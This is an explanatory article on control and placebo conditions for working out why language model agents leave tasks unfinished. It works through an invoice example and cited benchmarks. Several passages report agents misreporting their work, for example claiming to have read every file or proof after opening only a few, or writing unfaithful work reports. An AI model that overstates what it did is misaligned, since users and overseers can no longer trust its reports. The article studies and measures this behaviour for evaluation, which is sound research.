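# Workload-matched controls and placebo conditions in evaluations of language model task completion

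## Why does unfinished work not show what a model can do?

Workload-matched controls and placebo conditions are comparison runs that help evaluators find out why a language model left a job unfinished. Suppose a company asks a model to check 120 invoices against its purchase orders. The model opens 70 of them, writes that it has checked every invoice, and stops. Seventy invoices may be about as many as the model can check, or it may have been able to continue and didn't. Several other explanations also fit the run. To choose between them, an evaluator needs a second run that differs from the first in a known way. A workload-matched control keeps the amount and difficulty of the work the same and changes only the suspected cause of the shortfall. A placebo condition keeps the form, length or timing of a treatment, such as a warning or an extra document, but removes its active content. Neither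 term is an established name, and the practice appears under various labels in several research literatures.

### Agents, harnesses and the words for falling short

The model in the example works as an agent. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a system that plans and acts towards a goal in a complex environment with little human input. The model writes a call to a tool, such as a file reader. Software runs the call and returns the result, and the model then writes its next step. This loop repeats until the model ends it or it reaches a limit.

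A model's harness is the software that supplies its tools, prompts and memory. People also call it a "scaffold", and Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) is a glossary written in response to the confusion over these terms. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reserves "evaluation harness" for the separate software that runs and grades tests, and points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and its harness together. Unfinished work can therefore be due to either one.

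Workload is the amount of work a task requires, counted in items, steps, tool calls or tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). Difficulty is how often a given model fails a single item when that item is the whole task. A task made up of 120 easy invoices therefore has a high workload but low difficulty. The allowance is the number of tool calls, tokens or minutes that a run may use. Under-execution means doing less work than the user asked for, whatever the cause, so calling the invoice run under-execution does not explain why it happened.

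Capability is what a model can do under conditions that draw out its best performance, and elicitation means changing prompts, tools or training to create those conditions. Propensity is what a model tends to do under ordinary conditions when it could do otherwise. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) makes the same distinction. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports that systems with similar capabilities performed differently, in predictable ways, because they differed in propensities such as risk aversion. On a philosophical account cited in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025), a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". The invoice run does not establish whether the model tried.

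### Attempted, correct, complete

An invoice counts as attempted once the agent has acted on it, and as correct if the check gave the right result. The task is complete when the agent has handled every required item. Coverage is the share of required items that the agent handled, according to its recorded actions. Here it handled 70 of 120, or 58%. Coverage doesn't measure correctness, so a run can have many errors at full coverage or none at poor coverage.

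An evaluation also needs a rule for when an item counts as "handled". Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, studied a real counterpart of the invoice case, in which agents had to review whole collections of files. They counted a file as touched when at least one line unique to it reached the model through a tool. An agent that saw only line 1 could therefore touch a file without reading a defect planted on line 20. They measured separately whether the agent reported the defect. Unhandled items also differ from one another. The incomplete goals in *SkillHorizon* (2026), a benchmark of long agent tasks, include both blocked and unattempted work.

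The agent's own statement cannot replace any of these counts. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, annotated 435 work reports from real programming sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37.24%). In one session, an agent said it had repaired a database's set-up routine. It had edited the code, but the routine discarded every command it received, and the user found this out only when they restarted the server.

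### Rival explanations of the missing fifty

Perhaps the remaining invoices were too hard. They might be blurred scans, or in a currency that the model converts badly. If so, the model should also fail on them when it is given one at a time.

A model may also fail because the load is too great, even though each invoice is easy. *LEAD* (2026) describes how accuracy drops quickly on long sequences of reasoning steps even when every step is simple. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, isolated the effect by giving models a dictionary that paired common words with whole numbers, then naming one word per turn and asking for the running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, yet the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% whole-task accuracy within 15 turns. Accuracy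 on individual turns also fell. When the experimenters planted errors in the record of earlier turns, later turns got worse, but even with an error-free record, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start. Models that reason in writing before they answer were not affected by earlier errors and completed far more steps, with GPT-5 completing over 2,100 in a single turn. Load is therefore a cause of failure, but how much is too much depends heavily on the model and its settings.

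A model may leave a task unfinished because it reached an outside limit. Its context window, which is the amount of text it can take in at once, may have filled up, its answer may have hit a length cap, or it may have run out of time. Tools can also fail. *LiveAgentBench* (2026) describes tasks that failed because a website had shut down or a tool could not read a recording, although the agent had planned the steps correctly. In some benchmark logs that Kirgis and colleagues cite, tool errors account for half or more of the failed tasks. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), a test of robot control, some runs used up their budget before the agent gave its verdict, so they do not show whether that verdict would have been right.

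A model may leave work unfinished because it refused the request or misread it. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the five reviews in the study by Smyth and colleagues because its security safeguards blocked them. Scoring those runs as zero coverage would have counted refusals as inability. Misreading is harder to detect. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run of qwen3.7-max on a research task with several stages. After four turns and about 65 seconds, the model had produced a hypothesis, written no code, and closed with "Ready for your next instruction." The paper classes this as premature termination, but the closing words are equally consistent with the model having read the task as requiring a pause for approval after each stage.

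A model may also wrongly believe the work is finished, in the sense that its output treats the job as done. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) tested agents that navigate and manipulate objects, and separated the state of the task from the agent's report about it. In 65–88% of false reports of success, the agent had made no progress at all, so losing count near the end does not explain these results well.

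Finally, the model may have been able to continue but stopped early or worked less thoroughly, for example by opening all 120 invoices and comparing only the totals. This explanation worries people most, but a count of 70 alone supports it less than any of the others, since they all predict the same count.

A run can also go unfinished for several reasons at once. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) sorted failed runs by what happened after a tool error. In 48.6% of them, the agent kept making useless tool calls, and in 26.7% it stopped early or returned an invalid answer. Models with similar accuracy had quite different proportions of these failures.

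### What a pass rate hides

Many benchmarks score each run as pass or fail. On tasks made of many items this is severe on very small error rates. Let a model get each item right with probability *p*, independently of the rest, and let a single error fail the task. The chance that all *n* items succeed is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *p*^*n*. With *p* = 0.99 and *n* = 100,

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37.

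If a run passes only when all 100 items are right, a model that gets each item right 99% of the time, with independent errors, passes about 37% of runs. The other 63% fail even though the model attempts every item in every run and gets an average of 99 right across all runs. With 120 invoices, the pass rate is 30%, but raising reliability per invoice from 99% to 99.9% increases it to 89%. Sinha and colleagues calculate the length *H* at which success falls to a chosen rate *s*, given per-item reliability *p*: *H* ≈ ln(*s*)/ln(*p*). At 99% per item, success falls to one half at about 69 items.

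A model that never makes a mistake on an invoice but leaves part of the pile untouched in 63 of 100 runs also passes 37% of the time. Better arithmetic could help only the earlier model, and an instruction to keep going could help only this one. Records of each invoice distinguish the two. They are also evidence against explaining the original result, 70 of 120 invoices completed, by a constant, independent risk of failure on each invoice. That risk would have to be about 42%, which would be obvious when testing invoices singly, and the failures would be scattered through the pile rather than confined to the last 50 invoices.

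Sinha and colleagues assume independence and a constant rate only for illustration, and their own experiments contradict the constant rate. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, similarly proposed that an agent's risk of failure is constant for each minute that a human would need for the task. He has since withdrawn the proposal, concluding that the risk declines as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that success rates across tasks of different lengths cannot show whether the risk declines within a task. If some tasks are risky throughout and others safe throughout, the runs that last longest will mostly be on safe tasks, so the average risk will seem to decline even though it is constant within each task. The 37% therefore illustrates how much damage small errors can do, but does not predict how any particular model will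 fare on 100 items.

### Competence and performance

Psychologists distinguished competence (having an ability) from performance (showing it on some occasion) long before language models existed. For example, infants of six to nine months look towards objects that an adult names, well before they can say the words, so a test that required speech would miss what they understand.

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, applied this distinction to language models. They informally define a task demand as a challenge unrelated to the ability the task is meant to measure. For example, wrapping sums in a story changes the task demands of an arithmetic test, while using larger numbers makes the arithmetic itself harder. They tested 13 openly available models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), using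 a more demanding and a less demanding method for each ability. For digit puzzles and trick questions, the more demanding method was to have the model produce an answer, and the less demanding one was to have it choose between given answers. For word prediction and grammar, the more demanding method was to ask the model a question about the text, and the less demanding one was to measure directly the probability it assigned to each word or sentence.

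The less demanding method generally gave better results, and the gap tended to be wider for smaller models. This effect of size was statistically significant for digit puzzles, word prediction and, narrowly, grammar, but not for the trick questions. In one model that Hu and Frank followed through its training, the less demanding method also revealed abilities earlier. These were all base models, without the later training that turns a model into an assistant, and none of them worked through a long task. The lesson about inferring ability from performance carries over to agents, but the size of the gap does not.

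Remembering which invoices are done is arguably an auxiliary task demand. But a company that wants the whole pile checked also needs the record-keeping, so what counts as auxiliary depends on what the evaluator means to measure. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) discusses a similar case, in which the need to count may have hidden an ability to reason by analogy. Conversely, *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) cautions that a high score does not prove competence if a shallow trick would have earned it.

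### What a control condition does

A control condition changes one possible cause and keeps the others constant. If an agent stops after checking 70 of 120 invoices, evaluators can run it again with the same invoices and prompt but twice the time. If it then checks all 120, time was the obstacle. If it stops at 70 again, the cause is probably something else. Changing the number of invoices is trickier because a smaller set may also contain easier invoices, so evaluators have to match the two sets for difficulty.

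Placebos apply this reasoning to what the model receives. Utilisation is how far a model uses what it has, such as a document, a skill, a warning or a budget. A placebo condition helps show whether the content of a warning mattered or only its presence. A placebo task matches the real task in materials and length but leaves out the operation under study. For example, the agent opens all 120 invoices and copies out the dates without checking anything.

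*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested 14 models on patient advocacy by having them arrange medical care in simulated cases, with at most 150 actions per run. Of 1,053 incomplete runs, 744 ended because the agent declared the case finished with required work still open, and only 219 reached the action limit. Gemini 3.7 Flash never reached the limit in its 87 incomplete runs, so on these figures alone it seems to be a model that gives up.

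Vasudevan and colleagues then gave Gemini and Muse Spark 1.2 a verified route through each case and kept every other setting the same. The share of runs in which the model achieved everything without breaking a rule rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for Gemini and from 44.0% to 97.2% for Muse Spark 1.2, so both models could carry out the steps. The researchers conclude that the main problem for these two models was finding the route. That is reasonable, but the route also spared the models the work of searching, so the comparison doesn't show whether Gemini, which averaged about 46 actions per case, would have found its own way if it had kept looking.

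In another comparison, the same researchers removed delays, deadlines and decoy contacts. The two models' success rates fell by 7.8 and 11.3 points, although one would expect the change to make the cases easier. Some of the obstacles may have carried useful information. The researchers therefore do not use these obstacles as a control for difficulty.

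## How is a control matched for length and difficulty?

To match a control for length and difficulty, an evaluator has to measure both, because a version of a task that looks easier can turn out to be harder, as on BABA-Bench. For the invoice job, the evaluator has to choose which quantities to hold equal and how to count each one.

### The quantities to match

A control should match the task in both the number and the length of its items. In the file reviews that Smyth and colleagues ran, one agent touched 167 of 221 files (76%) but read 61% of the lines, and another touched 85 of 100 files but read 51% of the lines. A control with the same number of shorter files would need less reading. What the agent does with the items also matters. *Skill2Env* (2026), a method for generating practice environments for agents, has separate settings for the length of a worklist, the number of updates and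 the amount of interleaving, so two jobs with 120 items each can still differ in updates and interleaving.

Evaluators count input in tokens, using the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) of the model under test. Different tokenizers can give different counts even for short strings. Yinuo Liu notes in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) that a four-digit number takes five tokens in the Qwen and SmolLM2 models and three in OLMo and Llama. For output, evaluators need to count reasoning and answer tokens separately where the provider reports both, because both usually count toward the same token limit.

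A control should match the number of tool calls the job needs, because the number an agent makes is a result of the run. If each invoice takes two calls, one for the invoice and one for its purchase order, a job of 120 invoices needs 240 calls. An allowance of 150 calls would stop any agent after 75 invoices, and the run would look much like the one in the example.

Dependency depth is the length of the longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. Checking 120 separate invoices is shallow, since no invoice depends on another. Keeping a running total of them has a depth of 120, although the number of items and the text are identical. The evaluator can work out the depth from the task without running a model.

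Elapsed time is the least dependable measure of length, because a slow website adds minutes in which the model does nothing. It matters most when the model has a time limit, and the log should then record the model's time and the tools' time separately.

The evaluator measures each item's difficulty by running the model on that item alone several times, with the same tools and prompt as in the full run. A person's opinion of which invoices look hard cannot replace this measurement.

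### Why equal token counts are not enough

The easiest control to build has the same number of tokens as the real task but different contents. It may still differ in difficulty, because texts of the same length can require different numbers of operations and have parts that are easier or harder to tell apart.

The best evidence on how the number of operations affects success comes from *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2026). They gave 16 models batches of 2 to 2,000 items and asked for one combined answer, such as the number of positive film reviews in a batch. They used only items that every model had answered correctly when given one at a time. Success rates fell as the batches grew, and every model was below 20% at 2,000 items.

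To separate the effect of the number of items from that of their length, Chen and colleagues added irrelevant sentences to each item, which raised its average length from about 136 tokens to 326. Success rates for batches of the same size barely changed. Across all runs, success had a rank correlation of −0.61 with the number of items and −0.37 with total length, where −1 would mean that success always fell as the other quantity rose. Among batches of equal size, the correlation with length was close to zero. On this evidence, 20 long invoices would be much easier to process than 120 short ones with the same token total.

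Two features of the experiment make the collapse harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the combined figure was exactly right. With an error rate of one in a thousand per item, which is too small for their single-item test to rule out, only about 37% of 1,000-item batches would be free of errors. They also limited output to 20,000 tokens, or ten tokens per item in the largest batches, which may have cut off models that reason in writing. Neither feature undermines the comparison between padded and unpadded items in batches of the same size.

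The content of the surrounding text also affects difficulty. Yinuo Liu placed a target statement, which gave a four-digit code for a named thing, inside a longer text and asked models for the code. The surrounding text was either neutral (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence) or made up of statements in the same form as the target, some of which gave a different code for the same thing. The total length and the position of the target were the same in both conditions. With neutral text, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy stayed at or above 0.96 up to 32,000 tokens. With competing statements, its accuracy was between 0.11 and 0.21 at lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Direct contradictions caused most of the loss in accuracy. In texts of up to 2,048 tokens, the five models Liu tested scored 0.97 to 1.00 when no statement contradicted the target and 0.25 to 0.52 when at least one did.

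The models were small, with at most 3 billion parameters, and only had to find a single fact, but the result suggests that neutral prose is poor padding for an invoice control. A real pile of invoices contains repeat suppliers, similar totals and corrected copies of earlier invoices, which neutral prose lacks.

*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tried to add length without content by hiding the added tokens from the model's attention, the mechanism by which it draws on earlier text, while still counting their positions. Llama and Mistral models lost at least 7.9% with 30,000 hidden tokens, and the paper concludes that length is harmful by itself. Yinuo Liu repeated the procedure and also found a loss. In the code-finding task, however, Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 46 points at 32,000 tokens when the filler was hidden and none when the same filler was visible.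 Liu attributes this to the long gaps that hidden filler leaves in the numbering of positions, which models never encounter in training. If so, hiding the tokens is a poor control for length because it adds a separate difficulty.

Blank space is a risky filler because it can lower scores much more than visible text does. On a general-knowledge test, about 4,000 tokens of blank space reduced Qwen2.5-1.5B's score from 59.1% to 36.0%, while neutral text reduced it to 57.5%. It is safer to use visible text of the same kind as the real material, and to try more than one filler before attributing a drop in score to length.

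### Four designs

The simplest comparison gives the model each item alone, in a fresh run. If it gets nearly all of them right, item difficulty can't explain a large shortfall in the full run. The single-item runs must include the items the model missed in the full run, since it may have skipped the difficult ones. This design matches difficulty but not workload, so it can't distinguish a model that couldn't handle the workload from one that stopped early.

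Another design keeps the full workload and removes a suspected cause of failure. *ToolBottleneckBench* (2026) tested how agents cope with a large menu of tools. In six configurations that often reached the output limit, the large menu appeared to reduce performance by 43.7 percentage points when each response was limited to 1,024 tokens. With a limit of 16,384 tokens, the drop was 2.7 points. Most of the menu's apparent effect was therefore due to the output limit. Some responses still reached the higher limit, so even the 2.7-point drop can't be attributed to the menu alone. If the large drop had persisted, the experimenters could have ruled out the output limit as its main cause, at least for limits up to 16,384 tokens.

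The evaluator can also keep the full load and require an entry for every item, for example by giving the agent a form with 120 numbered rows. The form makes clear that the request covers every invoice, and it exposes omissions. If the agent fills in every row correctly, it could handle the load. The evaluator should check that each required item has its own entry, because a count of correct rows can miss omissions. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) audited a task from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of office work, in which an agent must leave a correct password record for each of five users. The file check counted correct rows, so five copies of one user's row would pass.

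Entries can also be false. In one of the reviews by Smyth and colleagues, an agent wrote that it had "cross-checked" 240 files, but it had never opened 219 of them. The evaluator should therefore require each row to include a detail that appears only inside the invoice, and compare the rows with the log of tool calls. A form also doesn't guarantee full coverage. In a variant of their experiment, Chen and colleagues required models to give an answer for each item before the combined answer. Models still left items out in 171 of 4,620 runs, nearly all with batches of 500 or more, and suggested working in smaller batches in only 27 of those 171 runs.

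Finally, a reference run shows that the job is possible. A person, a script or another model completes it with the same tools and allowance, as in the reference runs of SkillHorizon. This rules out missing files, broken tools and an allowance too small for anyone, but it doesn't show that the model under test could have finished.

A reference run is weaker evidence when its task is easier than the one being evaluated. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) tests how well agents remember long histories. To check the questions, it has a strong model answer them given the whole history. The model's success shows that the questions have answers, but not that an agent relying on its own stored notes could find them. A separate audit flagged 100 of the 2,667 questions as possibly flawed, so even a perfect agent might lose a few points.

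### The invoices, worked through

The figures in this example are invented. In condition A, the evaluator gives the model each of 120 invoices alone, several times, and 98% of its checks are correct. In condition B, the model receives all 120 with an ordinary request to check them. It processes 70 and gets 69 right. Condition C uses the same invoices, order, tools and allowance as condition B, but the model must fill in a row for every invoice. It processes 117 and gets 115 right.

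The model's accuracy on the invoices it processed is 98.6% in B and 98.3% in C, about the same as in A, but coverage is 58% in B and 97.5% in C. A model that processed all 120 invoices with the accuracy found in A would get about 118 right on average. The model gets about 3 fewer right in C and about 49 fewer in B, nearly all because it never processed those invoices.

An all-or-nothing pass mark would hide this difference, because at 98% accuracy per invoice, even complete runs would pass only about 9% of the time. That figure, like the formula from Sinha and colleagues, assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects them, so an agent that rechecks its work could do better.

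If repeated runs bear these figures out, 70 invoices was not the most that this model could process within its allowance. The comparison doesn't show that the model decided to stop. It may have taken the ordinary request to mean a sample, or it may have lost track of which invoices remained. Other results would have permitted other readings:

| Result | What it permits the evaluator to conclude | What remains open |
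|---|---|---|
| A is low, above all on the invoices that B missed | These invoices are hard for the model even alone | Whether the load adds to the shortfall |
| A is high; B covers all 120 but has many more errors | Accuracy falls under the full load | Whether the number, length or similarity of the invoices is responsible |
| A is high; B covers few; C covers nearly all | The model can get through the pile when every invoice needs a row | Whether the rows helped as a requirement, a clarification or a memory |
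| A is high; B and C cover few; a reference run finishes | The job is possible with these tools and this allowance | Whether the load defeats the model or it stops despite the form |
| A is high; B and C cover few; no reference run finishes | Nothing yet about the model's limits on the full job | Whether the tools, the allowance or the task is at fault |
| B covers few, but nearly all once a limit is raised | The limit contributed to the shortfall | Whether another cause would appear in a longer job |

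### When the entries also serve as memory

An objection to condition C is that the form both requires the model to deal with every invoice and gives it a record of those it has already done. If C succeeds because of the record, B may have failed because the model lost its place, which is a limit on what it can do unaided.

Ordinary working files often serve as both a reminder of what an agent has done and an instruction to finish. *FS-Researcher* (2026) describes a research agent that keeps its to-do list and logs as files. Its checklist includes checking whether every item on the to-do list is marked complete.

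A further condition can separate the effects of the record and the requirement by giving the agent only the record. The evaluator repeats B with its ordinary request, while the harness lists the invoices the agent has processed and shows the agent this list at every step. The list should contain only completed invoices, because empty rows would themselves prompt the agent to continue. If coverage rises to about 117, a record is enough to explain the gain in C. If it stays near 70, the record alone doesn't explain the gain, and the requirement becomes the more likely cause.

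The evaluator can test the requirement directly by making the agent submit a row for each invoice and then removing the submitted rows from its view. This version is harder to build because the agent's earlier tool calls usually stay in its context and form a rough record. The harness would have to treat those calls the same way in every condition. If neither version reaches C's coverage, the two functions may work only together.

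### Controls for a running total: WMF-AM

*Beyond Completion* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a written record can matter when a model keeps a running total. Its test, WMF-AM (Working Memory Fidelity – Active Manipulation), gives the model a starting number, such as a player's score, and a series of gains and losses. The model must state the final number without writing out its working. Hou and colleagues tested 20 open-weight models with 0.5 to 35 billion parameters. They used series of three, five and seven operations because all 20 models scored zero on an existing test with 200 operations, where no control could have lowered the scores further.

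They ran three controls on 15 of the models. The first was a single operation, on which 13 of the 15 averaged 0.957 accuracy. With seven operations, the average was 0.151. If errors had occurred independently at the single-operation rate, accuracy over seven operations would have been about 0.74 (0.957^7), so most of the drop must come from something other than ordinary arithmetic slips.

The second control replaced gains and losses with direct assignments, such as a new colour or location for an object, and accuracy averaged 0.98. Hou and colleagues call this a ceiling condition and conclude that the model's difficulty is not in following a named thing through several updates. That seems right, but each assignment overwrites the one before, so the model needs only the latest. The control therefore removes both the arithmetic and the need to accumulate changes, and the single-step result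 is needed to show that the arithmetic was easy.

Hou and colleagues call their third control "yoked". In the classical yoked design, one subject receives the same series of events as another, but the first subject's behavior doesn't affect them. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) uses this kind of control with agents that normally receive their own previous message as feedback. In the yoked condition, each agent instead receives a message it sent at the same point in a different episode. The messages look the same and arrive at the same time, but are unrelated to the current episode.

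In WMF-AM's yoked control, every operation is followed by its opposite, so the final score always equals the starting score. For example, a player gains 5 points and then loses 5. The 15 models averaged 0.80 on this control and 0.37 on the main test, and 14 of them did better on the control. Hou and colleagues take this as evidence that accumulation is the difficult part, since the control still requires the model to read and parse the same kind of operation.

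The match is weaker than it appears. The published example for a depth of three contains six operations, compared with three in the main test, and the control used depths of 2 to 12 where the main test used 3 to 7. Extra length should make the control harder, so this mismatch can't explain the better scores. The larger problem is that a model can get full marks by ignoring every operation and repeating the first number. Hou and colleagues reply that the model must process each operation to verify that the pairs cancel, but the scoring does not require this. Llama 3.1 8B scored only 0.34, so not every model used the shortcut. A better control would leave one operation without its opposite, at a position that changes from trial to trial. Copying the first number would then fail, and the model would still not need to keep a long running total.

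The same weakness affects the argument from prediction. Across 20 models, scores on the main test had a rank correlation of 0.61 with scores on a set of ten agent tasks. The yoked scores had almost no correlation with the agent scores (−0.03, across 15 models). Hou and colleagues infer that tracking a total matters for agents and parsing does not. But if many models can get a good yoked score by copying a number, we would not expect that score to predict much, whether or not parsing matters.

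Nearly all the models reached 0.93 or more when the prompt allowed them to reason in writing. They therefore failed at seven operations mostly because they had to do the sum without notes, which makes the memory objection to condition C serious. Checking invoices should depend less on notes than keeping a running total does, because an agent that has lost its place can still check the next invoice correctly, though it may check one twice or miss one.

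### The same output limit can favour either side

Yi Liu (2026), in *LLM Capability Limits*, ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 64 tasks at low and high reasoning effort, with five limits on the length of its output. Each task was its own control, since the two settings faced the same problem under the same limit. The number of tasks solved was:

| Output limit (tokens) | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
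| 512 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,024 | 35 | 48 |
| 2,048 | 62 | 52 |
| 4,096 | 63 | 62 |
| 8,192 | 63 | 64 |

With a limit of 1,024 tokens, high effort solved 23 tasks that low effort missed, and low effort solved 10 that high effort missed. With a limit of 2,048, high effort solved one task that low effort missed, and low effort solved 11 that high effort missed. Both differences were statistically significant. An evaluator who tested only one limit would have had good evidence for a ranking that reversed at the other.

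The cause was the length of the answers, since the same token limit constrained the high-effort setting more. Every high-effort failure at limits up to 4,096 tokens was an answer that ran into the limit, and every answer that the model finished at high effort was correct. The sweep covers one model and one set of tasks, so the limit at which the order changes will differ for others. Yi Liu's check is still easy to copy, as it only involves recording how each run ended before counting it as a failure.

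A practical way to find a high enough token limit is to raise it until the scores stop changing. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), raising the limit from 256 to 1,024 tokens improved 197 of 512 answers and harmed none. On a different set of 1,319 questions, limits of 1,024 and 4,096 tokens gave the same result 99.47% of the time. The models used only 2.9 more tokens on average under the higher limit, so a generous limit can add little computation when models don't use it.

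Average token use close to the full allowance is another sign that the limit ended most of the runs. In *The Coupling Tax* (2026), Qwen3-8B used 99.7% of a 256-token allowance on school mathematics problems and ended its answer naturally only 1.4% of the time. With a 512-token allowance, it used 89.8%.

Raising the token limit does not help some models finish their answers. In *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026), a guessing game between models, Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort spent 30,000 to 61,000 tokens reasoning on a single call and reached the limit before finishing its visible answer. A higher limit only led to more reasoning, so the experimenters ran it at medium effort. They ran the other models at their own highest settings and objected to matching token counts across models, arguing that this forces some of them into settings they do not normally use. This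 objection is reasonable when the aim is to rank models, but a common limit is still the right choice for comparing the same model under two conditions, provided that neither condition reaches it.

Matching two conditions on token use doesn't make them equivalent. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) limited Qwen3-4B to 2,048 tokens on mathematics problems. The model hit the limit in 93.3% of runs, and its accuracy fell from 62.4% to 31.9%. Two versions of the model trained to reason more briefly used about as many tokens as the limited model and scored 61.0% and 62.3%.

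Model settings also need checking. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) compared models with reasoning switched on and off, and counted how many items each could handle. Reasoning token counts showed that in eight of 90 pairs the provider had ignored the request to switch reasoning off. In 16 of the 77 pairs that remained after exclusions, the reasoning version reached its output limit before it started giving wrong answers, so the paper treats those item counts as lower bounds on what the models can handle.

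Matching must also account for the invoice form. If each row takes 40 tokens, condition C requires 4,800 tokens of output that B does not. If the conditions share a tight token limit, the model could stop early in C because of the form, and the evaluator would wrongly conclude that it could not get through the pile.

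## Do agents read everything they are asked to read when it fits within their limits?

Opening a file is one of the easiest steps an agent can take, so difficulty explains little when an agent leaves files unopened. The file reviews by Smyth and colleagues make up OverclaimBench, an evaluation suite for coding agents. It mainly compares agents' final reports with their actions, but the same runs also show how much of a feasible reading task current agents complete.

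In each of five scenarios, the agent gets a folder of files and has to write a one-page brief about them. Each folder contains one to four planted defects, such as a fraud alarm whose automatic response is switched off.

| Scenario | What the brief must decide | Files | Tokens | Share of the smallest context window | Planted defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit | The main risks in a billing service | 100 | 17,381 | 3.5% | 4 |
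| Infrastructure review | What to fix first in a set of configuration files | 100 | 53,616 | 10.7% | 1 |
| Release check | Whether a payments service can ship | 221 | 99,792 | 20.0% | 4 |
| Proof review | Whether a set of mathematical proofs is ready for sign-off | 240 | 380,878 | 76.2% | 3 |
| Sprint planning | Which tasks a software team must do next | 519 | 133,374 | 26.7% | 3 |

Eight commercial models ran in their makers' command-line programs, such as Claude Code and Codex, and four open-weight models ran in Claude Code. Each model had 20 runs per scenario. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three scenarios, which left 1,140 runs.

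A file counts as touched if one line unique to it reaches the model. A hit from a keyword search is enough, and so is a line read by a subagent (a helper that the main agent starts, with its own context), but a file name alone is not. Even under this lenient rule, 774 runs (67.9%) left at least one file untouched. Claude Fable 5 did best, touching every file in 47 of 100 runs. Grok-4.6 and GPT-5.6-terra each did so in 18 runs, and Gemini did so in none of 40.

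This score is all-or-nothing, so a run that misses one document of 519 counts the same as a run that misses 500. In a companion experiment, six of the models worked without subagents, and 57% of their runs were incomplete although mean file coverage was 86.9%. The typical gap is therefore smaller than a reader might infer from the 67.9%. However, counting touched files overstates how much the agents read. Only 19.3% of runs in the main experiment read every unique line, and 17.8% of the runs that touched every file read less than half of the lines.

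Agents seldom disclosed these gaps in their final reports. In 409 of the 774 incomplete runs (52.8%), the agent explicitly claimed a complete review, and in another 213 (27.5%) it did not mention the gap. Smyth and colleagues call both kinds of report misleading. The overall rate of misleading reports was 80.4%, ranging from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. In the most extreme example they print, Claude Sonnet 5 touched one proof out of 240 and wrote that it had read all of them in full. In a subtler case, GPT-5.6-terra wrote truthfully that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" but did not mention that it had never opened 85 of them.

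Claude Opus 4.8 sorted the incomplete runs into these categories, using each agent's report and a list of the files that agent had missed. When the researchers repeated each judgment eight times, all eight agreed for 91.1% of runs. Most disagreements were about whether the agent had claimed full coverage or only failed to mention the gap, and both count as misleading. The repeats show that Claude's judgments are consistent, but they don't show that a person would sort the reports the same way.

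### What the controls exclude

Smyth and colleagues counted the tokens in every folder and compared the totals with the context windows of the eight commercial models. The files alone could not have filled any of these windows. Even the proof review takes up only 76% of the smallest, Grok-4.6's, which holds 500,000 tokens. The count leaves out the agent's instructions, its reasoning and anything it reads twice, which on Grok-4.6 must all fit in the remaining 119,000 or so tokens. The researchers say they cannot rule out an effect of context limits for the open-weight models.

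The smallest folder, the security audit, has 100 files totaling 17,381 tokens, yet Claude Fable 5 touched only 41 of them in one run. In another run, GPT-5.6-luna read every line of the same folder without subagents. A full context window can't explain why Fable missed the other files. The number of files might, since Chen and colleagues' batches show that models can fail on many short items long before they run out of context.

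An outside cut-off can't explain the gaps either, because every run ended on its own. The files were also accessible, since at least one run in each scenario touched all of them. Eight DeepSeek and Qwen runs ended without delivering a review, some with a message that work was still under way. Smyth and colleagues reran these and used the second attempts, which removed a relevant kind of failure from the results. That is reasonable in a study of what finished reports claim, and it changed no pooled result by more than half a point, but a study of unfinished work would need to count the original runs.

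The open-weight runs also show that results can differ under the same model name. DeepSeek-V4-Flash missed 61% of planted defects when one company served it and 42% when another did, with the same harness and tasks.

Before the main runs, the researchers checked the planted defects in three ways. A model given only the relevant files reported every defect, so those files contained enough evidence. When the researchers repaired a defect and changed nothing else, the model no longer reported it, so its reports were not stock warnings that it would give about any billing service. When a defect depended on several files, the model did not report it if any of those files was missing, so an agent normally has to read all of them to find the defect.

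These checks test whether an agent can recognise a defect, but they provide little evidence about whether it could have opened more files. They also don't measure difficulty well enough for a matched control, which would require showing that each of the twelve models can find the defects. The checks show only that a model can. Success may also depend on how the request is worded. In a follow-up, the researchers gave a model a single faulty proof and asked for the usual sign-off. In some runs, the model approved the proof and restated the faulty step in its correct form, as though the file contained the standard argument.

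In the full reviews, agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when all its evidence had reached them and 1.8% of the time when it had not. The low second rate shows that agents rarely reported defects correctly by guessing. It also supports the coverage measure, because if the log had missed much of what agents read, many defects would appear to have been found without evidence. Even with all the evidence, agents failed to report about one defect in six, so full coverage would not have led them to find every defect. Runs that touched every file missed 32.4% of defects.

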